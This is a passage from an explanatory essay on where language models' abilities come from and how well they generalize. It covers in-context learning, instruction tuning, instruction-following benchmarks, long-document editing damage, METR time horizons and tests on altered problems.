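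Nobody yet knows how much of a leading commercial system's reasoning ability comes from prediction training and how much from reinforcement learning. The controlled experiments with reinforcement learning described above used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and companies rarely publish enough about their data to repeat the comparison. Longer training might add strategies that barely appear in short runs. Companies also train on many subjects at once, so a system that reasons well about both law and algebra may have practised both, in which case its breadth is not evidence that skill in one produced skill in the other.

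## How do models adapt to new instructions and examples?

No company can train a model on every task in advance, but users can set new tasks in the prompt. For example, a user might show the model three invoices with their account codes and then a fourth without one, leaving it to work out the coding scheme, or might state the scheme and ask the model to apply it. Both are in-context learning, since the model's weights do not change, but they draw on different abilities. A base model such as GPT-3 can often pick up a task from examples, but it can't follow arbitrary instructions without further training, as *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) points out. If compression explains how models adapt, it should also explain this difference.

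### Why prediction rewards inferring the task

Documents usually keep to a topic and a format. A model that works out early on what kind of document it is reading will predict every later line better, so training to predict text rewards this inference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea into a theory. They assume that a hidden "concept" lies behind each document and determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for instance, a nationality follows a name and an occupation follows the nationality. The model never observes the concept and has to infer it from the text so far. When a prompt contains examples, the same inference identifies the task:

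P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities and ends with "Canada:". Suppose also that 80% of such lists in the training text gave each country's largest city and 20% gave its capital. When a country's largest city is not its capital, a list gives the city that fits its pattern 95% of the time and the other city 2% of the time.

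| Examples in the prompt | P(capitals) | P(largest cities) | P(Ottawa) | P(Toronto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 21% | 76% |
| Peru: Lima, Japan: Tokyo | 20% | 80% | 21% | 76% |
| The same, plus Turkey: Ankara | 92% | 8% | 88% | 9% |
| The same, plus Australia: Canberra | 99.8% | 0.2% | 95% | 2% |

Lima and Tokyo are both capitals and largest cities, so they don't change the odds. Ankara is 47.5 times as likely in a list of capitals as in a list of largest cities, which raises the odds that the list is of capitals from 1:4 to about 12:1. If the list continues with "Ottawa", encoding it takes 2.3 bits without the examples and less than 0.1 bits after all four. A model that updates its guess about the task therefore compresses such lists better, and it doesn't need separate training to learn from examples.

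Real prompts contain jumps that are unlikely in ordinary text. A prompt that lists people and their nationalities can go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography wouldn't do. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still settles on the right concept if each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps take away. Longer examples help because they provide more information about the concept.

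To test the theory, they trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed to learn this way when the training text had only one concept, which left nothing to infer, when its tokens followed one another at random, or when the prompt used a concept outside the original five. On this account, a model selects a task it learned in training, which is a much weaker ability than learning a new one.

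Loss did not reliably predict this skill. With the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer had the same loss as a 12-layer one but scored 84.7% against 81.2%. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that size helps in ways that loss does not capture, but the margins of error overlap. There is better evidence that loss misses something in the result for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. It scored 95.8% despite having a slightly worse loss than either transformer. Architecture made a large difference here, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it barely mattered when they compared models trained on the same text.

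Real models also depart from the theory. The order of the examples does not affect the final probabilities in the table above, but reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' transformer by 10 to 40%, and GPT-3 is similarly sensitive. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a more direct objection. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after generating further examples itself. Researchers found in 2024 that language models violate this condition. The Bayesian account is probably best read as an explanation of what prediction training rewards, not of what a trained network calculates.

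### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed induction heads as a mechanism for in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that works with another head in an earlier layer to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Mira Voss", a name the model has never processed before, and later repeats "Mira", an induction head can help the model predict "Voss".

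1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Voss" now holds a record that "Mira" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Mira", the induction head searches for positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "Voss".
3. The induction head copies "Voss" towards the output, which makes it more probable as the next token.

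The search needs records written by an earlier layer, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in single-layer models. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so it is general in the same way as the clock network's addition. Olsson and colleagues use this property to test for induction heads by feeding the model the same sequence of random tokens twice. Statistics memorized in training don't help predict random tokens, so a head that predicts the repetition must be using the context.

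"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. Most of the improvement came in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed and the loss curve showed a bump. Changing the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later shifted the timing of the improvement by the same amount. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the in-context learning.

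Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off the induction heads in somewhat larger models than they had, using artificial token sequences. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to use the context. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

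Copying alone can't explain the answer "Ottawa", which appears nowhere in our list of cities. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads can also match the current item with an earlier one that merely resembles it. A head could then match Canada with Turkey and signal that a capital comes next, while other parts of the network look up the capital. Olsson and colleagues observed some heads that seemed to match similar items this way, but they call their case for large models circumstantial.

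### When the ability covers new tasks

The training data determine whether a model learns from its context. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained networks to label pictures of handwritten characters, each shown after other labeled pictures. A network could solve the training problems by memorizing every character's label or by finding the label in the context. Networks relied on the context when there were many rare characters and when characters came in bursts, appearing several times in one sequence and then not again for a long time. Memorizing a label helps little if the character rarely appears, but the context helps whenever the character repeats. Ordinary text has both properties, since a surname may appear many times in one article and almost nowhere else. When a few characters were common and most were rare, as with words, the same network learned both to memorize labels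 and to use the context.

In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues tested whether a model can solve tasks that were not in its training data. Each task was a hidden linear formula, and a transformer had to predict the formula's output for a new input after seeing example pairs of inputs and outputs. When the training data contained only a few formulas, the transformer predicted as if no others existed, like the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts. Once the number of formulas passed a threshold, it solved new ones about as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method for estimating such a formula from examples.

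This is good evidence that variety in training can lead a model to learn a method for new tasks instead of only selecting among known ones. It also complicates the compression argument. The best possible predictor of the training data would consider only the formulas used in training, so the transformer became general by falling short of that ideal. Rissanen's principle offers a possible solution because it also counts the length of the model, and a general method is shorter than a long list of formulas.

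The new formulas were still linear, so they differed from the old ones only in their numbers. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes another result in which transformers handled classes of function absent from pretraining. None of these experiments used a language model trained on ordinary text, and nobody has a list of the tasks that such text contains.

### From examples to instructions

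A base model has trouble with instructions because it predicts how text will continue. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may respond with another question, because many web pages are quizzes. That prediction is reasonable but doesn't help the person asking. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable answers.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2021 that the effect carries over to tasks outside the training set. They rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions, sorted them into types such as translation and sentiment, and trained a model called FLAN on every type except the one they would test. Tuning improved performance on the missing type for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models of 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity. But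 a 2022 version of FLAN, trained on about 1,800 tasks, improved much smaller models too, so the mix of tasks evidently mattered as well as model size.

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) notes that such gains led people to believe the models had learned to follow instructions, and sets out to test that belief. But a model might score higher simply because it learned from tuning to produce an answer of the expected form.

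John Hewitt and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). They first trained base models on answers alone, without the instructions. The models then followed instructions, although nothing in this training connected a request with its answer. Next they trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles or solving school mathematics problems. These models still gave ordinary answers to many other kinds of request, although a model trained only on mathematics might be expected to treat every request as a mathematics problem or to break down. A few hand-written rules also brought out some of this behavior in a base model. The rules made the model more likely to stop, less likely to repeat itself, and more or less likely to use certain words.

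For everyday requests, then, tuning mostly brings out an ability that the model already gained from prediction training. On the Bayesian account, the base model can already predict a helpful reply but gives too little weight to the kind of document in which a request is followed by one. Tuning raises that weight, which takes little training and hardly depends on the subject. The underlying ability must already be present, which in Snell's experiments required a low enough pretraining loss. Some developers now include instructions and answers in pretraining, so a newer "base" model may have had some training in following instructions before anyone tunes it.

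### Unfamiliar constraints

The case for revealing is weaker when an instruction sets exact conditions on the answer. IFBench, a test from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes requests from real conversations and adds rules that a program can check. For example, no two consecutive words may start with the same letter, or a keyword must appear at an exact position. IFBench has 58 types of rule, compared with 25 in the older test IFEval, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

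*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of rules and had difficulty with new ones. If tuning had simply revealed a general ability to obey any rule, we would expect models to follow new rules about as well as familiar ones of similar difficulty. Prediction training probably prepares models poorly for new rules, since few documents state an arbitrary rule about wording and then follow it.

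Scores have since risen, but unevenly. The table compares results that Ai2 published in May 2026 with each model's score on the Intelligence Index, in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines several tests, including IFBench, into one number.

| Model | IFBench | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 57 |
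| Claude Opus 4.7 | between 54.3% and 58.6% | 57 |

Models with the same overall score differ by at least 15 points on IFBench. xAI's Grok 4.20 led at the time with 82.9%. Grok 4.3 has since taken first place on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, with 83.3%. Complex instruction following may be a fairly separate skill. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that it overlaps little with the coding and tool use that labs train most heavily, and that it rarely improves as a by-product.

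A high score on IFBench is also becoming weaker evidence of generalization. The benchmark's makers released a training set, IFTrain, that uses the automatic checkers as rewards, as *LIFT* (2026) describes. Developers can therefore train models on this kind of request, even if the rules in the test are new. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rules seem contrived and that a program can't check many of the conditions real users set.

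### Many instructions at once

A model that usually follows each instruction will still often break at least one when given many, just as a model that gets most tokens right can still get a long answer wrong. If it follows each of twelve instructions 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all twelve just over half the time.

A dozen instructions is a realistic number for working software. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions that average 1,723 words and about 12 conditions, and reports that models rarely follow the longest ones perfectly. IFScale, a test from the company Distyl AI, goes further, requiring a business report that includes every keyword on a long list. As the list grew, performance across 20 models declined in three distinct patterns, and models favored earlier instructions. Models would not show that bias if they followed each instruction with the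 same fixed reliability, so a crowded prompt must also change how well they follow individual instructions. Newer models have replaced most of those in both tests, so the scores are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies.

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, tested newer models on following long corporate policies while using software tools. Claude Opus 5.5 leads this test, HANDBOOK.md, with 52.3%, followed by two other Claude models and then Grok 4.7 with 44%. This nearly reverses the order on IFBench, where Grok models led and Claude models trailed. The comparison is rough because the models are newer and the tasks involve much more than obeying rules, but it is another reason to doubt that "instruction following" is one skill.

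### Knowledge found only in the prompt

A prompt can also contain facts and rules that were not in the model's training data. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 such contexts written by experts, including the laws of a fictional country, altered scientific definitions and new product manuals. Its 1,899 tasks require a model to apply this material, for instance by deciding a case under the invented laws. When the researchers removed the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks, so recall from training is almost no help.

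With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In May, the Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), reported that GPT-5.4 led with 27.9%. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the best score may now be higher. Scores were lower in *CL-bench Life* (2026), which applies the same researchers' approach to everyday material such as group chats and personal records. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of those tasks.

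The low scores on CL-bench are largely due to strict marking. Tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements, and a model gets credit only if it meets them all. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous goods and asked for a command that skipped the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual in the prompt contained no such command. The model had learned part of the manual, but it failed the task because its alternative plan left out the legally required request for airspace, which made the plan unsafe.

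Scores also depend on the judge, so results from different judges are not comparable. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge, and a separate evaluation in *From Context to Skills* (2026) gave that model 21.1%, close to the original figure. But when *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge, only 3.7% of GPT-5.4's own answers passed. The paper suggests that the judge was too strict and also attributes the low score to formatting errors.

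Models fail at these tasks despite having the information they need. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its context, and 71.6% to an explicit statement there. Dou and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context, more than half involved misusing it, and 35% involved breaking a formatting rule, with some answers failing in several ways. CL-bench therefore tests whether models follow stated requirements at least as much as whether they learn new knowledge.

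Dou and colleagues also conclude that models are worse at discovering a law from data than at applying one stated in the prompt. Models averaged about 12% on tasks they class as empirical discovery and simulation, roughly six points lower than on the other groups. This would fit the theory that models mostly select tasks they already know, since they can't already know a newly invented law. However, this group also had the longest contexts, and longer contexts lowered scores throughout the benchmark. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall average. Its low scores in this group came from tasks with observational records and simulated environments, where a model has to do several things besides find a law.

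## Can models keep a long document or a long task on course?

A long document can fail even if every sentence in it reads well. A 40-page supply contract, for example, needs a plan that gives each subject its own place. It must give the same notice period in clauses 4 and 31, and it shouldn't state the payment terms twice in different words. When the client asks for a new delivery schedule, the next draft must change only the schedule.

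Average loss is a poor measure of any of this, just as it can hide whether a model has learned arithmetic. A model can predict most of the contract's tokens from nearby text, and only a few, such as the notice period and the guarantor's name, depend on something many pages earlier. A model that guesses those few from nearby text has almost the same average loss as one that uses the earlier passage, but it would write a contract that contradicts itself. The broad correlation between compression and benchmark scores doesn't cover long documents, because Huang and colleagues left out inputs longer than 1,900 tokens.

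Pretraining also measures how well a model continues text someone else wrote, but when a model drafts, it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

### What limits the length of a draft

In 2024 most models could not produce a long document in one go. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words on subjects such as the history of the Roman Empire. The longest outputs were about 2,000 words, although such models could process inputs of up to 100,000 tokens.

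Either the models could not write more, or later training had taught them to stop early. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 180,000 chat examples with the longest answers removed.

| Longest answer in the training set | Share of examples kept | Longest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
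| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ in fewer than 2% of their examples, but the longest output doubled between them. Since pretraining had included much longer texts, the limit on output length evidently came from fine-tuning. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, models began to write more than 10,000 words. As with everyday instruction following, a little further training brought out an ability the base model already had.

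GPT-4o wrote these long examples using a program called AgentWrite, which first has the model plan the main point and word count of each paragraph. The model then writes the paragraphs in order, with the plan and all the earlier text in its prompt.

The researchers tested this method on 120 writing requests, each with a required length. The length score is 100 for an exact match, 50 for a text half the required length, and zero for one that is at most a third as long or at least four times as long. GPT-4o also scored the quality of each text, including its accuracy and coherence. On requests for at least 4,000 words, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 86.8 and its quality score from 85.3 to 87.5. In a variant where the model wrote each paragraph without access to the others, quality fell to 80.9 and the texts were markedly less coherent. Even the sequential version sometimes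 repeated earlier points.

Judging by these scores, a plan helps, but GPT-4o was rating its own writing, and an overall rating is a weak test of whether clause 31 agrees with clause 4. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that general-purpose measures of similarity, including ratings by GPT-5.4, missed small changes between two versions of a document. These measures accounted for at most 25% of the variation in scores from programs that compared the contents item by item.

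### Editing without damage

Laban and colleagues built those programs for DELEGATE-52, a test of repeated editing in 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, fiction and music notation. Every edit is paired with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage without writing a correct answer for each edit. Each instruction starts a new session, so the model can't look back at the original.

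The scoring depends on the field. For recipes, the program ignores a reordered list of ingredients but penalizes a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter. Most documents in the main experiment had 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that they didn't need. The table gives the average score for six of the 19 models, where 100 means the document is intact. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one edit and its reversal lowered the score by 10 points or more.

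| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

After 20 edits, the top three models had damaged an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. A short trial would not have predicted these results. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

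Most of the damage came from a few bad edits, not the steady decline that the averages suggest. Large losses accounted for more than 80% of the total damage for each of the top three models, which otherwise often returned a nearly perfect document. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it. Someone skimming the result will probably notice a missing section sooner than a wrong number.

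GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8. Letting it read and write files and run code lowered its score from 71.5 to 68.3, though the tools were basic and the test excluded edits that a short program could do alone. In a separate run of 100 edits, its score fell to 58.7 and was still declining.

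The field mattered even more. In Python, 17 of the 19 models preserved the file almost perfectly through all 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. If keeping a document intact were one general skill, we would expect models that can do it with Python to come closer with recipes and fiction. Scores were generally higher on repetitive documents with a dense structure, which are also easy to compress. But the researchers note that developers can reward models automatically in fields with such documents, so reinforcement learning may explain the pattern as well as pretraining does.

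This is a demanding test, since few people ask for 20 sweeping changes and then reverse half of them. It also can't always distinguish damage done by an edit from damage done by reversing it. Scores can also rise as models improve. GPT-5.4 scored 57 points higher than GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, and companies have released stronger models since Laban and colleagues ran the test in the spring of 2026.

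### How errors add up

Long tasks are subject to the same arithmetic as long answers and long lists of instructions: with accuracy p on each independent step and no repairs, a model completes n steps with probability p^n. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
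| 90% | 0.003% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps. Small improvements in compression could therefore matter a great deal over a long task, if they make individual steps more accurate.

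Checking a model's steps can lower the rate of uncorrected errors, just as greater accuracy would. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, and a check catches 90% of those errors in time for the model to redo the step correctly. The rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. This works only if the check misses few errors and the corrections introduce no new ones.

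Real errors aren't independent, and their rate isn't constant. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 after making one edit and reversing it. If it had kept 94.3% of the remaining content each time, it would have scored 56 after ten rounds of editing and reversing, but it scored 71.5. Presumably, some combinations of document and edit cause repeated errors while others cause none. The test also reuses edits, and a passage lost the first time can't be lost again when the edit is repeated.

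### Following a plan for many steps

In other tasks, accuracy falls as the work goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

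Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without intermediate reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

The growing length of the conversation was one cause. To look for another, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors.

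Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it follows from training to predict the next token. A transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a good predictor should predict one. The same sensitivity to context lets a model learn a task from a few examples. But when the context contains errors, better prediction of the text makes the model's work worse, which is a problem for the claim that compression alone produces competence at long tasks.

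Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. But the software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Removing the history also helped models without this training, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

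The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, even very large models handled no more than six. With reasoning, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5 was about 99.99% accurate per step and Claude about 99.95%.

These models have since been replaced, and the task is artificial. A few lines of code would do it without error, and a model can add the numbers in groups instead of one at a time. A model that succeeds may therefore still fail at real work, where it must also choose the steps. But failure at such a simple task shows that a model can go wrong even when it has the necessary knowledge and a correct plan.

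### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit METR, similarly observed that agents, which are models that act through software tools, often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed on half of the tasks.

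To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks and runs the model about eight times on each one, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but more recent estimates are closer to four months.

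The largest figures are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with too few failures to locate its limit. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, 2026) reports that METR gave a similar warning about the Mythos result.

Doubling the length of the tasks a system can complete is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. The tenfold rise in task length from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within this range, so it probably required less improvement than the later rise from 40 minutes to several hours.

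A 50% success rate is too low for most delegated work, and the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In February 2026, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%. If a constant error rate per step were the only cause of failure, the first figure would be about 3 times the second, as in the table above, but it is nearly 14 times. Tasks that take people equally long must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the model, which may solve one ten-hour task almost every time and another almost never.

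### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks are also more clear-cut than most jobs. Lee points out that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. That goes too far, since moving from minutes to hours on the same kinds of task is still progress, but the hours measured on these tasks can't be applied directly to office work.

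*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

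OpenAI's records of its own work also suggest shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

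Several months earlier, Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% success rate on METR tasks about 12 hours long. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI and METR chose different tasks and judged success differently. OpenAI's figures roughly doubled in seven months, so agents are improving at real work too, from a lower starting point.

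These measurements mostly concern software and AI research, where an agent can often run a program or a test and learn at once that a step has failed. This makes checking easy and gives developers a reward to use in reinforcement learning. Documents usually lack such a signal. For example, a contract with the wrong notice period can still read smoothly. However, readers can still use a report with a clumsy paragraph, while one misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. A software horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't show whether a model can keep a 12-hour report consistent.

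Some documents allow similar checks. After splitting a ledger into separate files, a model could check that their amounts add up to the original total, which would reveal a lost payment. A novel has no such total, so someone has to reread it to find errors.

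## Do these skills hold on problems unlike the training data?

A model that reliably edits ledgers and repairs programs may have been trained on thousands of similar tasks, so we can't tell from its success how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. To find out, researchers have altered familiar problems and invented puzzles whose rules the model must discover. More recently, companies have given their models questions that no mathematician had answered.

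### Skill that training data can buy

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone doesn't reveal how well a system generalizes, because a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at a task. A person who plays chess well must have had some general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, including ones its developers did not prepare it for.

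He stated this in the algorithmic information theory that also underlies the compression argument. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over the tasks it can learn to a given standard, of

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of a successful solution that is missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples. Priors are the useful information a system starts with, and experience is the useful information it takes in while learning. If two systems reach the same standard, but one needs ten times as much information to get there, that system gets a tenth of the other's score. If the training examples cover every case in the test, the difficulty and the score are both zero. A model trained on library cards from every county would therefore score zero for predicting their check digits, even though its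 predictions would be perfect.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence.

A practical reply is that most people who use a system want skill and don't mind how the system got it. Chollet himself accepts performance as the right measure when all we want from a system is the specified task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick described giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a tiny programmable keyboard with no public instructions that he knew of. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games for it on the first try. When asked to start a business, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to find construction projects for equipment sellers.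 Mollick called the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps.

If a model has enough skills, few requests will fall entirely outside them, and many new jobs will be combinations of old ones. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a bolder claim by Anthropic, that its model controls physical robots better than its predecessors even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. But the pretraining text presumably included robot code and manuals, so these tasks may not have been very unfamiliar. Chollet's distinction matters more in practice the more often real work goes beyond the training data.

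### Familiar problems with one change

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed an assumption behind tasks that models already did well. For example, they gave models sums in base 9, where 46 + 35 is 82 instead of 81, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models usually did better than chance but clearly worse than on the ordinary versions. We would expect this if a model relies on narrow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, since a rule about decimal results between 150 and 180 gives the wrong answer in base 9. People also find base 9 harder, though someone who understands carrying can usually work it out given time.

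R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested whether a model's performance depends on how probable the text is. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. This gap is a direct result of training on prediction, because such a model tends to produce probable text even when the task has nothing to do with probability. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason using reinforcement learning, did much better overall but still made more mistakes on improbable text.

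GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, turned school arithmetic problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, although the best models lost very little. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more, in some cases by as much as 65%. For example, if a gardener picks 30 pears on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and three of Tuesday's pears are small, the total is still 50. A model that answers 47 has treated the remark about size as an instruction to subtract, probably because numbers in school problems nearly always matter.

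Newer models have replaced all of these. A high score on the same tests today would be hard to interpret, because developers can train on any number of generated base-9 sums, ciphers and altered word problems. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how prediction-trained models fail than of what current systems can do.

### Puzzles that grow longer

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a louder argument when they published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they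 had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test partly measured how much a model could write. Moving a stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The table is based on an assumed ten tokens per move and 99.9% accuracy on each.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
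| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
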